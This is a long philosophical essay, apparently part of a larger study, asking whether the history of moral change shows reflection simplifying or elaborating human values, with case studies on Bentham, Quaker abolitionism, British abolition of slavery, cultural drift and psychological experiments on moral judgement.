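A second part of the study could address hindsight, which weakens the derivability test whenever the person applying it knows which norm won. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes language models limited to text from before 1930. The researchers had people talk with either such a model or a modern one to test whether this changed their belief that morality has declined. One could instead give the older model later findings about wetlands or factory farms, ask it what should be done, and see whether it arrives at the modern norm.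 It should also get the relevant facts for norms that some people proposed but few accepted. If it derives those just as readily, its success with the accepted norms is weak evidence that they were derivable.

The debates are also imperfect evidence of what politicians value, because speakers give the reasons they think will win votes. A member who cares only about the marsh may talk only about floods. Private letters and diaries might be more candid, but far fewer survive.

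## Did people who reasoned from simple principles anticipate later moral change?

A few people argued for modern norms when hardly anyone else accepted them, and some wrote down the principles they reasoned from. If those who started from one or two simple principles usually accepted modern norms earlier than their contemporaries, moral change may have been moving towards what such principles require, which would support the simplification hypothesis.

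In *Future-proof ethics* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that reasoning from simple principles does help people anticipate moral change. Most people rely on common sense, which he defines as the intuitions they pick up from those around them. In the past, people who did so approved of slavery and of hanging men for homosexuality, and Karnofsky sees no reason to trust common sense much more now. He argues that our intuitions tend to follow our interests and the fashions of our time, that we mistake disgust for moral judgement, and that we are bad at thinking about complicated situations. He suggests deriving our views from a few principles, which we can examine far more thoroughly than hundreds of separate intuitions. He compares this with physics, where anyone can guess how a vase will fall off a desk, but someone who knows the law of gravitation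 can also predict unfamiliar cases.

One risk of reasoning from simple principles is that a mistake in a principle affects everything derived from it, whereas a mistaken intuition about lending money may do no damage elsewhere. Karnofsky's comparison with physics obscures this risk.

### The three pillars

Karnofsky's system has three parts, which he calls pillars. Systemization means looking for a small set of principles and deriving everything else from them. Sentientism, which Singer shares, is the view that every being able to feel pleasure or pain counts morally. Thin utilitarianism means giving all benefits and harms consistent weights, so that enough small benefits can outweigh any harm. On this view, sparing enough people a speck of dust in the eye would be worth more than saving a life.

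The case for consistent weights comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose a charity gives up five school places to save a child from drowning in one town, but refuses to give up four to save a child in another. If it had refused in the first town and agreed in the second, it would have saved just as many children and kept one more school place. So someone who cares only about the people she helps has a good reason to use the same exchange rate everywhere. She could also be consistent by putting a life before any number of school places. Harsanyi's theorem excludes this by assuming that a small enough risk of a terrible outcome is worth taking for a modest benefit, which most people accept when they drive to the shops.

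These pillars simplify values less than they seem to, since someone could accept all three and still have a dozen basic concerns. Consistent weights give people a common unit for their concerns but don't reduce their number. Karnofsky deliberately leaves open what makes a life go well. He also keeps personal rules against deceiving people and breaking his word, and applies utilitarianism only where it doesn't conflict with them.

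### Can evolution explain partiality away?

Karnofsky needs a way to tell distorted intuitions from reliable ones. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer offer one in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012). They defend Sidgwick's axiom that one person's good matters no more than anyone else's, which they call universal benevolence. Sidgwick had found egoism equally rational and lost hope of choosing between the two. De Lazari-Radek and Singer try to resolve this with a debunking argument, which undermines a belief by showing that people would hold it whether or not it was true.

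Early humans lived in groups of up to about 200. Those who looked after themselves, their relatives and their partners in cooperation left more descendants, so we would expect people to think such partiality right even if it isn't. People who made sacrifices for strangers outside the group would have left fewer descendants, so natural selection can't directly explain belief in universal benevolence. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that people reach this belief by reasoning, as they do higher mathematics. They call the argument "persuasive but not decisive" in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016).

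The philosopher Roger Crisp replies that natural selection would favour people who help their relatives rather than pure egoists, so the argument does not undermine egoism either. In a 2025 article with the same title as the original paper, Crisp says he has nonetheless come to find egoism less credible than utilitarianism, partly because he now doubts that there is a lasting self for an egoist to favour.

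De Lazari-Radek and Singer also point out that thinkers in several religions independently arrived at the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would want to be treated. Cofnas answers in *The Golden Rule* (2022) that only Christians made it the core of morality. The rabbi Hillel did tell a convert that it was the whole of the Torah, but classic rabbinic texts describe fifteen things as equal to the whole law, including circumcision and living in Israel. Cofnas adds that any teacher who wanted people to cooperate might think of asking them to imagine themselves in another's place.

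Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, grants de Lazari-Radek and Singer their claims about evolution but argues that their conclusion still doesn't follow. Universal benevolence requires counting everyone's good equally, which leaves open what is good for anyone. Singer would start with the belief that suffering is bad. Yet hardly any belief is easier to explain by evolution, since animals that avoided injury were more likely to survive and leave descendants. If such an explanation discredits a mother's belief that she should put her own child first, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad. We might keep the belief about suffering because it still seems true on reflection, but then the mother may keep hers for the same reason. According to Kahane, some beliefs about the good life might survive the argument, but only odd ones, such as the belief that it consists of ascetic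 contemplation.

Kahane's reply seems right, and it weakens one of the main arguments for expecting reflection to simplify values. If people gave up every concern that evolution can explain, they would have almost none left. So they need some other reason to keep the concern about suffering, and that reason may also justify keeping friendship, family loyalty and much else.

### Bentham's record

Karnofsky also cites the example of Jeremy Bentham, who died in 1832. Bentham derived his politics from the single principle that we should maximize happiness, and he held many views that became common only much later. The table gives his positions on five subjects.

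| Subject | Bentham's position | Change in the law |
|---|---|---|
| Slavery | No compensation for slave traders (letter, 1789), but slaves should be freed gradually | Britain banned the slave trade in 1807 and ended slavery in most colonies from 1834 |
| Women | No good argument against their voting, but the prejudice against it is too strong for now (constitutional writings, 1820s) | British women could vote from 1918, and on equal terms with men from 1928 |
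| Sex between men | Should not be a crime (essay, about 1785) | Legal in England and Wales from 1967 |
| Death penalty | Only for the worst murders (manuscripts, 1770s), then not at all (pamphlet, 1831) | Britain ended it for murder in 1965 |
| Animals | The law should protect them from cruelty (footnote, 1789) | Parliament first protected farm animals in 1822 |

Summaries often make this impressive list look tidier than it was. The blog Butterflies and Wheels quotes an article on the 1789 letter, in which Bentham supported Prime Minister William Pitt's opposition to paying off the traders. But according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Utilitarianism and Empire*, critics fault Bentham for weighing the security of slave owners' property against equality, which led him to favour gradual emancipation. Reason's *The Happiness Philosophers* credits him with advocating women's suffrage by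 the end of his career, yet he left women out of the electorate in his model constitution. *Jeremy Bentham*, a profile in an online introduction to utilitarianism, lists the abolition of corporal punishment among his causes, but in his manuscripts on punishment he proposed a whipping machine that would strike every offender with the same force.

The most striking example is Bentham's essay on sex between men, written when England still hanged men for it. Bentham checked the usual justifications for punishment against the facts. People said that it made men weak, but he pointed out that it had been common among Greek and Roman soldiers. They also said that it reduced the population. Bentham answered that if this were a reason to burn such men, celibate monks ought to be roasted over a slow fire. Since the men consented and nobody else was harmed, he found no reason to punish them.

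### Utilitarians on the other side

The principle of utility led William Thompson and James Mill, Bentham's closest ally, to opposite conclusions about votes for women.

The judge James Fitzjames Stephen was also a utilitarian, and his *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873) attacks John Stuart Mill. Mill thought society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. Stephen thought coercion was justified whenever its aim is good, it is likely to work and it does more good than harm, and he was willing to use it in support of religion and morals. He also rejected Mill's case for equality in marriage. He argued that somebody must have the final say, and compared the husband to the captain of a ship and the wife to his lieutenant. He expected women, whom he considered weaker, to suffer most if the law treated spouses as equal partners who could separate as they pleased.

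Later opinion has turned against Mill's views on empire. He worked for 35 years for the East India Company, through which Britain ruled much of India. In *On Liberty* (1859) he defended despotism as a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided that it aims at their improvement and achieves it. Bentham, by contrast, had urged the French in 1793 to free their colonies. Cain (2011) places Bentham among critics of empire who thought that the nation as a whole gained nothing from it, while a few well-connected groups benefited and misled everyone else about its value.

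These men disagreed mainly about facts, such as what makes wives safe or whether foreign rule improves people. Utilitarians seem to have anticipated later opinion best where the facts were easy to see, such as that a beaten horse suffers or that sex between consenting men does no obvious harm. Where the answer depended on predicting how a whole society would respond, utilitarians could argue for either side, and men who benefited from the existing arrangements often concluded that those arrangements were best. Karnofsky hopes that principles will protect us from this kind of bias, but they can't if the bias enters through our beliefs about the facts.

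### Do we remember the utilitarians because they won?

Suppose that in 1790, 64 writers each took sides on five disputed questions by tossing a coin. On average, two of them would have chosen the eventual winning side on all five. If later generations read only those two, both would seem to have had remarkable foresight. Bentham and Mill may owe some of their fame to having been on the winning side, and far fewer people now read Stephen. Bentham and Mill also helped their side win, and people can influence public opinion without having foreseen where it was going.

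Bentham's essay on sex between men largely avoids both problems because it did not appear in full until 1978. It can't have made him famous, and it could have had little influence on the reform of 1967. But admirers can also select from his unpublished papers, which include a defence of torture in rare cases, such as when a prisoner refuses to reveal something the public urgently needs to know. He derived that defence from the same principle, and most states have since agreed to ban torture without exception.

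Vacchablogga's *The argument from predictive success* (2019) examines the philosopher William MacAskill's version of the argument, which treats a thinker's bold moral claims like the predictions of a scientific theory. Boldness matters because anyone who invents a moral theory today can adjust it until it supports votes for women. Bentham had no incentive to do this, since adjusting his theory to please his readers would have made it less accurate. MacAskill compares Bentham and Mill with Kant, who thought masturbation worse than suicide and had doubts about giving away one's hair. Vacchablogga objects that this comparison sets the utilitarians' greatest successes against Kant's greatest failures, when a fair test needs a representative sample of each thinker's views. For instance, Kant condemned European conquests overseas in 1795, and he looks better on that subject today than Mill does.

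Vacchablogga also suggests that the utilitarians may have succeeded only because they rejected arbitrary distinctions between groups of people. This would explain their views on women and slaves, though not on the death penalty. Alternatively, happiness may be one good thing among several, so promoting it usually leads to the right answer. Under either explanation, Bentham's successes are compatible with idealized values that contain many basic concerns. Karnofsky himself calls the record suggestive and "far from a slam dunk", and allows that it may be better evidence about the kind of person who becomes a utilitarian than about utilitarianism.

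### Quakers and natural rights

Quakers opposed slavery a century before Bentham wrote about it. In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested to their fellow Quakers that the Golden Rule applies to people of every descent and colour. In the 1730s another Quaker, Benjamin Lay, condemned slavery and the death penalty, refused to eat meat and would not use anything that slaves had made. His community expelled him, but by 1776 Philadelphia's Quakers were expelling members who kept slaves. Elizabeth Heyrick, an English Quaker, called for immediate emancipation in 1824, when Bentham and most leading abolitionists still preferred gradual emancipation.

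The marquis de Condorcet reached many of Bentham's conclusions from natural rights. He condemned slavery in 1781, although he too wanted to phase it out, over about seventy years. In 1790 he argued that women have the same rights as men because both can feel, reason and acquire moral ideas. He answered the objection that pregnancy made women unfit for politics by pointing out that nobody had proposed to disqualify men who get gout every winter. He also held that sex between men, without violence, violates nobody's rights and should not be a crime. France decriminalized it in 1791.

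The Golden Rule and natural rights are simple principles too, so these cases give some support to Karnofsky's advice to reason systematically, but not to his choice of utilitarianism. Bentham, Lay and Condorcet were all willing to apply a principle where their neighbours made an exception. Their principles were not enough, since most Christians had accepted the Golden Rule for centuries while tolerating slavery. Lay was also not much of a monist, since he cared about humility, plain living and obedience to God as well as animals and slaves.

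### Privacy and wild places

People who reasoned from simple principles should have been worst at anticipating concerns that emerged later and could not be derived from those principles. Privacy and ecosystems are good tests, because people seem to value each partly for its own sake, not only for its effect on welfare.

Bentham did not anticipate the modern concern for privacy, and several of his proposals offend it. His Panopticon, published in 1791, was a circular building in which an inspector at the centre could watch every prisoner without being seen. He thought the design would also suit schools, hospitals and workhouses. He also suggested tattooing everyone's name on their wrist, as some English sailors did, to make crimes easier to solve. These ideas follow from his principle if constant observation improves behaviour and people get used to it. He did support the secret ballot, because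 it protects voters from bribes and threats. Mill opposed it because he thought a vote was a public trust that citizens should exercise openly. Britain adopted the secret ballot in 1872 despite such objections.

Mill came closer to later views about wild places. In his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), a century before Leopold's land ethic, he wrote that he would take no satisfaction in a world with "every flowery waste or natural pasture ploughed up" and every wild animal exterminated because it competed with people for food. He hoped that the population would stop growing long before then. Few economists of the time would have agreed. His reason was that people need solitude and natural beauty to think and to form aspirations. He anticipated the norm of preserving wild places, but not the belief that they matter apart from anyone's experience of them.

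Karnofsky's sentientism excludes the belief that ecosystems matter for their own sake, because ecosystems such as marshes feel nothing. If people in 2200 hold that belief, they may find sentientism as narrow as Karnofsky finds common sense. He could answer that they would be mistaken, but then he would be judging later opinion by his principles and could no longer use it to support them. The Whanganui tribes, who valued their river long before the 2017 act, had not derived their concern from a general principle.

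### A fair way to keep score

Bentham's admirers and critics can both keep adding examples, so a fair test would have to fix the sample in advance. A researcher could draw a hundred writers on morals and politics at random from the *Monthly Review*, a London magazine founded in 1749 that tried to cover every new British book. The sample would then include authors who are now forgotten. One group of coders would read only each author's general principles and judge how few and how systematic they were. Other coders, who had not seen those judgements, would record each author's position on forty questions. These questions should come from the controversies of the period, because a list drawn up today would favour matters on which opinion has changed. The researcher should also decide beforehand which later date's opinions to compare those positions with.

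The score has to count both misses, where the author accepted the common view and opinion later moved away from it, and false alarms, where the author rejected the common view but later opinion did not follow. If opinion changed on ten of the forty questions and an author dissented on eight, including six of those ten, her hit rate is 6/10, or 60 percent, and her false-alarm rate is 2/30, or about 7 percent. Her score is the difference, about 53 percentage points. An author who dissented on everything would score zero because both rates would be 100 percent, and so would an author who never dissented, because both rates would be zero.

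The researcher would then check whether authors who reasoned from fewer principles scored higher than others from the same country and decade. She should count close associates as a single case, since Mill, for example, learned his utilitarianism from his father and Bentham. Even a clear result would show only that systematic thinkers agreed more with later opinion, not that later opinion is better.

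Nobody seems to have run such a test. Alex Hill and Jaime Sevilla's *Attempt at understanding the role of moral philosophy in moral progress* comes closest. They chose two milestones, women's political rights and animal welfare, before searching for the ideas that led to them. They found weak evidence that philosophers produced new insights about women's rights. On animals, philosophers seemed mostly to organize and legitimize what others had already noticed. Ruth Harrison's *Animal Machines* (1964), for example, exposed conditions on factory farms mainly by reporting facts, eleven years before Singer's *Animal Liberation*. But Hill and Sevilla spent only about eight hours on the project, did not sample thinkers or count false alarms, and had no rule for weighing the evidence. They decided not to continue without a more concrete method.

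## How much of past moral change came from reflection?

Even predicting every later change in moral opinion would reveal little about idealized values if thinking played no part in those changes. Japanese women gained the vote in December 1945, four months after Japan surrendered to the Allies. Suffragists had argued for it for decades, but defeat and occupation determined when the reform came. Countries also change their moral rules because they have grown rich or want to resemble a powerful neighbour. Such changes don't show what people would have concluded if they had thought harder.

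The derivability test can't settle how much of past moral change came from reflection. Women's suffrage passes the test, because William Thompson derived it in 1825 from premises his opponents accepted. But a norm can be derivable even if hardly anyone adopted it by deriving it.

### Peace, citizenship and prosperity

Buchanan and Powell reserve the fullest sense of moral progress for improvements that people bring about through their moral capacities. If a change in the environment wiped out many infectious germs, far fewer people would suffer, but it would be strange to call this moral progress. People have also made improvements for reasons that may not have been moral. In AD 212 the emperor Caracalla gave Roman citizenship to nearly all the free men in his empire, and some historians think he wanted more taxes and recruits, or hoped to prevent revolts. Stronger states, along with markets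 that rewarded people for getting on with strangers, may explain much of the roughly fiftyfold fall in European murder rates, and a king could keep the peace just to protect his revenue.

The fall in the murder rate is a mixed case, however, because many people now refrain from killing strangers out of conviction. Fear of hanging may have come first, and the conviction later, among people who had grown up in peaceful towns. A conviction that began this way might well survive reflection, but reflection didn't produce it.

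Later in the book they argue that inclusive morality, which gives real weight to strangers and foreigners, depends on favorable conditions. On their account, people evolved to be wary of outsiders when outsiders were likely to bring disease, violence or competition for food. People tend to develop narrow loyalties where such threats are severe, but can develop wider sympathies where governments, medicine and trade have reduced them.

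If this is right, people could still endorse wider sympathies on reflection. Rawls wanted considered judgments to come from people who are not frightened, and safe people may judge better. But comfort can distort judgment too. People in a quiet suburb may have forgotten what loyalty is for, which is obvious to people whose village faces a raid every autumn. Someone with idealized values would understand both situations and might not agree with the people in the suburb on every point.

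Wealth is not enough to improve values. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown pointed out that the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery. He called the idea that wealth improves values wishful thinking. Buchanan and Powell's claim can still be true if security and wealth make inclusive morality possible without guaranteeing it.

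### How Britain came to abolish slavery

Hardly anybody in the eighteenth century needed a new moral idea to condemn slavery. Roman and medieval lawyers had called it contrary to nature while permitting it as a custom of nations, and Europeans had discussed natural rights for generations without applying them to Africans. One old defence was that slavery was merciful, because the captors in a just war could have killed their prisoners instead. In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says that people in the middle of the century came to treat this defence as a convenient fiction. It had never fitted the plantations well, since children born there had not fought in any war. People who give up a justification because it doesn't fit the facts are reflecting. Brown says he now gives such changes in ideas more weight than he did in his book *Moral Capital* (2006).

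The book's main theme, though, is the gap between judging something wrong and doing anything about it. Brown compares slavery to eating meat, which he does even though he considers it indefensible. If many Britons already disapproved of slavery, the hard part is explaining why some began to organize.

Quakers were the first to do so, and initially they were mostly concerned with themselves. They feared they had become too much like their neighbours, and giving up slaves was a way to show what being a Quaker meant. They had no priesthood that could silence dissenters, so a few objectors could keep objecting until they won. It also helped that Pennsylvania could manage without slaves. In Barbados, where the whole economy depended on slaves, the Quakers quickly silenced their own dissenters and never became important abolitionists. The two groups shared a religion, so what each had to lose probably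 explains much of the difference.

The quarrel that led to the American Revolution then made slavery a political issue. Colonists demanded their natural rights, and British writers called them hypocrites because they owned slaves. The colonists answered that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side wanted to free anyone, but by blaming each other for slavery they both treated it as wrong, and opposing it became a sign of virtue. The Quaker publicist Anthony Benezet used the talk of natural rights to bring the antislavery cause to a wider public. In 1787 Thomas Clarkson and others founded a society in London to end the slave trade. Clarkson campaigned until Parliament banned the trade twenty years later, and he also hoped the campaign would make his name. Brown does not think such motives made the abolitionists insincere.

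The best-known rival explanation is the historian Eric Williams's argument, in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), that Britain gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. MacAskill (2022), in *What We Owe the Future*, explains why most historians now reject this. In the years before abolition, Britain's colonies were producing more sugar than the rest of the world combined. Sugar prices rose by about half when slavery ended. The government paid slave owners £20 million, or 40 percent of its annual spending, and did not finish repaying the loan for this until 2015. Britain also spent nearly 2 percent of its national income each year from 1807 to 1867 on suppressing the slave trade. Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable.

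Industrialization may also have increased support for abolition. In *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, Figueroa and Fouka (2023) collected about 12,000 petitions that British towns sent to Parliament against the slave trade and slavery between 1788 and 1833. Industrializing parishes sent more. Because these parishes might have differed from others to begin with, Figueroa and Fouka also used coal deposits and the sites of fifteenth-century water mills to predict where industry would grow, and found the same pattern. In 1833, MPs with industrial interests were more likely to take the abolitionist side.

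These MPs had little to lose from abolition. Only one manufacturer in Parliament had links to plantations, compared with 30 percent of MPs with merchant interests, 15 percent of the gentry and 7 percent of those with noble titles. But if only income had mattered, the nobles should have been friendlier to abolition than the merchants, and they don't seem to have been. Figueroa and Fouka think values explain the difference. In speeches on all subjects, industrialists used more words for harm and fairness than other MPs, and nobles used fewer. Word counts are crude evidence, but these are consistent with how the groups voted.

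On this account, Britain could have abolished slavery without many people changing their minds. Industry gave more power to a group that already disliked slavery and did not depend on it for income. Some apparent revisions of a society's values may therefore be cases of one group gaining influence over another.

Luck also helped the abolitionists. After William Pitt died in 1806, a ministry that included several long-standing opponents of the slave trade took office and pushed abolition of the trade through Parliament in the year or so it lasted. In 1832 Parliament reformed its elections for reasons unrelated to slavery, and the new members were much more open to the abolitionists. A large slave revolt in Jamaica the previous winter had also persuaded some MPs that slavery endangered the colonies.

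### Was abolition likely?

MacAskill asks whether abolition was more like electricity, which people were bound to adopt once they understood it, or more like neckties, which men adopted nearly everywhere but might easily not have. We can't compare independent cases, because abolition spread around the world in a single wave. Brown thinks no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or pressure.

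Brown leans towards seeing abolition as contingent, like neckties. He thinks an antislavery movement was very unlikely to arise, since nothing like it had existed before. But he also thinks that once it existed, and each generation had to fight over the question again, some kind of legislation became far more likely. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, notes that Brown stresses the unusual moment after Britain lost its American colonies, while MacAskill stresses the choices that activists made.

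MacAskill also discusses a more moderate view from the historian David Eltis. Eltis argues that once people in north-western Europe believed everyone had a right not to be coerced, the demand for consistency put pressure on slavery. This is close to Singer's mechanism. MacAskill answers that people can live with an inconsistency for a very long time. The American constitutional amendment that abolished slavery in 1865 made an exception for punishing criminals. In 1901 Mississippi began building Parchman Farm, a prison where convicts picked cotton under threat of the whip, and it ended the worst practices only in the 1970s, under legal pressure. Twentieth-century dictators also revived forced labour on an enormous scale. Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers during the Second World War.

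Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill gives too much credit to moral campaigners and too little to revolution, war and the buying out of slave owners. MacAskill hardly discusses the revolution in Haiti, where slaves freed themselves, and Schliesser does not recall any mention of the American Civil War in the book. He also complains that MacAskill neglects earlier opponents of slavery and the many cultures that did without it. Schliesser's objection also affects how we measure moral change. Enslaved people greatly outnumbered everyone else in Jamaica, and presumably most of them had always thought their own enslavement wrong. A poll of the whole island might have found much less change in opinion between 1780 and 1833 than the change in the law suggests.

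The dispute over contingency is mostly about whether a campaign would form and whether Parliament would act. Idealized values depend instead on what people conclude on reflection, and the record on that is more consistent. The Quakers of Germantown condemned slavery in 1688 and Condorcet did so in 1781, before there was a British campaign to copy. About a fifth of British men over 15 signed petitions against slavery in 1833, and very few of them can have owned slaves. Brown points out that signers gave up almost nothing, which is a reason not to admire them too much. Having little at stake also makes their judgement more trustworthy, since Rawls excluded judgements made by people who stand to gain. Many probably signed because their neighbours did, so the petitions are weaker evidence than Condorcet's essay. Still, it seems likely that reflection would have led most people to condemn slavery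 in any century, and that interests, politics and luck determined when their governments acted.

### Cultural drift

Sexual morality, attitudes to authority and the treatment of animals have all changed without anything as well documented as the campaign against slavery. The economist Robin Hanson thinks that much change of this kind is drift. In his view, cultures stay well adapted only if there are many of them and the badly adapted ones die out. A few centuries ago there were thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, and famine, plague and war regularly destroyed those whose customs served them badly. Today a few large, rich and peaceful cultures have absorbed most of the others, and they rarely die. Their values still change quickly through activism and fashion, and little corrects those values when they go wrong. Hanson's main example is the birth rate, which in most rich countries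 has fallen too low to replace the population.

Hanson judges values by whether they help a culture last, but on reflection people might reject that standard and keep values that fail it. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade its members to have children, have almost died out, yet someone could understand this and still become a Shaker. Hanson's explanation of where modern values came from is more troubling than his standard, because if few people reached those values through reflection, their spread is poor evidence of what reflection leads to.

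Sauer, by contrast, argues that social change is biased towards improvement. As societies grow, they bring more people into cooperation on fairer terms. New scientific findings discredit prejudices about groups, and people who try new ways of living show others that the old rules were unnecessary. Only some of this is reflection. Someone who drops a prejudice because he learns that it is false has reflected, but someone who treats foreigners fairly because he now trades with them may not have.

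Moral argument theory predicts that opinion will move towards the side with better arguments from harm, fairness and liberty, and opinion on sex and the family has done so too consistently for purely random drift to explain. But this movement may not require much reflection either. If people keep whichever views sound best in conversation, opinion could move steadily in one direction without anybody examining those views closely. In 1929 the publicist Edward Bernays arranged for women to smoke in New York's Easter parade and called their cigarettes "torches of freedom". Equality was a good argument for letting women smoke in public, but it also helped sell them cigarettes, which would kill many of them.

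Inconsistencies suggest that people have not examined their views. Americans increasingly accept that consenting adults may sleep with and marry whom they like, yet Texas banned marriage between first cousins in 2005 and Tennessee did so in 2024. The usual reason given is the risk of inherited disease in the couple's children. But the added risk is only a few percentage points, and no state stops people from marrying because they carry a serious genetic disorder, even when the risk to their children is much higher.

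### Progress and the passage of time

People in any period are likely to see their own views as progress, whatever those views are. Suppose a society answers 100 yes-or-no moral questions, and each generation changes five answers chosen at random. People looking back will disagree with their parents on five questions, with their grandparents on nine or ten, and with their ancestors five generations back on about 20. They will think opinion has moved steadily closer to the truth. Their descendants will see the same pattern and count them among the mistaken. Because random changes can produce this impression of progress, it is not evidence that anyone reasoned well.

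Karnofsky, who wants ethical views that will still look good after further moral progress, has replied to this objection. By progress he means changes that a person would endorse after learning and thinking more, not whatever people happen to believe later. He proposes to defer to a version of himself who had done the things he expects to improve his judgement, rather than to his actual future self, who might have been brainwashed. He asks readers to consider particular changes, such as the acceptance of homosexuality, and expects most to agree that these were improvements, but he does not claim that present society is better overall than past ones.

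This reply works as a definition, and is close to the definition of idealized values, but it does not make the historical record more informative. A reader who grew up after a change will usually endorse it, and she can't easily tell whether she does so because she has thought about it or because everyone she knows agrees. Even if she is right, the process that caused the change may be unreliable. A publicist who persuades people to wear seat belts, for example, could also persuade them to smoke. To treat a past change as evidence about reflection, we need some independent sign that people reasoned their way to it, such as arguments that persuaded people who stood to lose from the change.

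### Do individuals widen their concern as they mature?

Studying individuals directly avoids some of these problems. *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that children often come to care less about distant beings as they grow older. If reason widens moral concern, as Singer thinks, they might be expected to care more as they learn to reason. In one study, researchers told five- to ten-year-olds about a child who was hungry or had fallen over, and asked whether a bystander had to help. The younger children in all five countries thought parents, friends and strangers all had to. In Germany and the United States, older children thought only parents did. In India and Japan, older children generally still thought friends and strangers had to, and in Uganda they were more likely to think so than younger ones.

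Children also seem to give animals less moral weight as they grow up. American five- to nine-year-olds tended to save two dogs rather than one person, while adults tended to save one person rather than a hundred dogs. But some evidence suggests that concern for other people grows with age. Older children, for instance, give more of their stickers to strangers and make more sacrifices to correct inequalities between others. Marshall and colleagues consider what children think people ought to do, which may differ from what they do themselves.

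Young children have a simple rule that anyone who can help must help. Older American children also consider how people are related and how much they may choose for themselves, so in this respect their values are more elaborate. It is unclear whether reflection caused this change. Children may be responding to the fact that time and money are limited. They may also absorb ideas about personal choice from adults. The differences between countries favour the second explanation, since children everywhere learn that helping takes time and money, but only some conclude that strangers need not help.

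### Changing one's answer

Adults sometimes change their moral judgments within days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a single available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, such as how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and how much alcohol they had drunk. Each session had 60 pairs, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The 404 people in the analysis completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answers to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

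Keswani and colleagues also measured how complex each person's way of deciding was. If wᵢ is the share of a person's decisions that feature i accounts for, the measure is the entropy of the shares:

complexity = −Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ

Someone who looks only at waiting time has a complexity score of 0, and someone who weights all eight features equally scores ln 8, or about 2.1. Among the half of participants who gave the steadiest answers, complexity tended to fall from session to session as they relied more on the features they cared about most, while it stayed high among the rest.

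This could be a small-scale case of reflection simplifying values, but Keswani and colleagues point out that tired people also take shortcuts, and that choices alone can't show whether reflection or tiredness was the cause. The features also aren't basic concerns, since how long a patient would live and how likely his body is to reject the kidney both affect how much good the transplant would do. A participant who stopped looking at one of them may have cared about the same things as before.

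Instability of this size does not explain large changes in public opinion, because random changes mostly cancel out. If each of 1,000 people gives an atypical answer one time in ten, the overall result will usually shift by only about a percentage point from one poll to the next. Between 1990 and 2020, the share of Americans who approved of sex between adults of the same sex rose from 20 to 60 percent. The instability matters more for the idea that a person has a definite set of idealized values, since her answer to a hard case may depend on the day she considers it.

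Societies can also reason in ways that studies of individuals would miss. Sauer argues that moral progress happens in institutions rather than in individual minds, and the English law on forgery may illustrate what he means. In the early nineteenth century, forgers could be hanged, and juries often refused to convict them. A juror had only to decide that the man in front of him should not die, and needed no general view about punishment. In 1830 hundreds of bankers petitioned Parliament to drop the death penalty for forgery because they wanted forgers convicted, and Parliament did so within a few years. A general rule gave way to judgments about particular cases, as it might in Rawls's method, but different people did each part. The jurors made the judgments, the bankers noticed the conflict for selfish reasons, and Parliament changed the rule.

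## What does the record predict about idealized values?

A historian might show that people in some country argued about wild places for a century and ended up valuing them for their own sake. This would be good evidence that idealized values are elaborate only if three things were true. First, the arguments must explain the change, rather than wealth or fashion. Second, the country must not simply have copied its neighbours. Third, much longer reflection, of a kind nobody has ever completed, must preserve the change. Inferring from the decline of old prohibitions that idealized values are simple requires the same assumptions.

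### A hypothetical calculation

Some invented numbers show how much these doubts matter. Suppose a woman gives the elaboration and simplification hypotheses a probability of 50 percent each. She then learns that a society has acquired a new basic concern. She thinks this had a probability of 0.6 if reflection elaborates values and 0.3 if it simplifies them. By Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, her new probability for elaboration is:

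(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 67 percent

Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the change had nothing to do with reflection. In that case its probability was the same under both hypotheses, say 0.5. The probability of the change is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55 under elaboration and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.40 under simplification. Her probability for elaboration rises only to 0.55 / 0.95, or 58 percent. If she also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the early effects of reflection are no evidence about its final result, her probability rises only to 54 percent.

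More cases would help if they were independent. Five independent cases, each as doubtful as the one that moved her to 58 percent, would move her to 83 percent. But if four of the five countries copied the fifth, she has only one case and should stay at 58 percent.

She should also ask how the historian found the case. If he searched ten societies and told her only that at least one had gained a concern, her estimate should rise only to about 51 percent. Even without any doubts about reflection, the probability of finding at least one such society is above 0.99 under elaboration and about 0.97 under simplification.

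### Fewer cases than there seem to be

In their 2025 Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that liberal values spread over the past two centuries because many societies reached the same conclusions. The spread may have been a single wave that could easily have gone differently, for instance if China had industrialized first or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Or industrial economies may reward liberal societies, in which case the trend could end once machines leave human labour with little economic value. Countries may also conform because it makes trade easier and war less likely.

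Pressure to conform can eventually change what people believe. In 1890, after years of pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, which the Church had endorsed. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A researcher would be wrong to count them as a separate group that reached this view through reflection.

People who reached a conclusion before anyone powerful held it, such as the Quakers of Germantown, are better evidence than countries that adopted it later. But there were few of them, and most were Europeans or their descendants, who had read many of the same books.

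Even a reliable cause of past moral improvement may not help with the questions that remain. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that women and oppressed minorities won many of their rights by arguing, marching and striking. Chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do this, and engineers might one day design digital minds that never complain about how we treat them.

### New technology and new concerns

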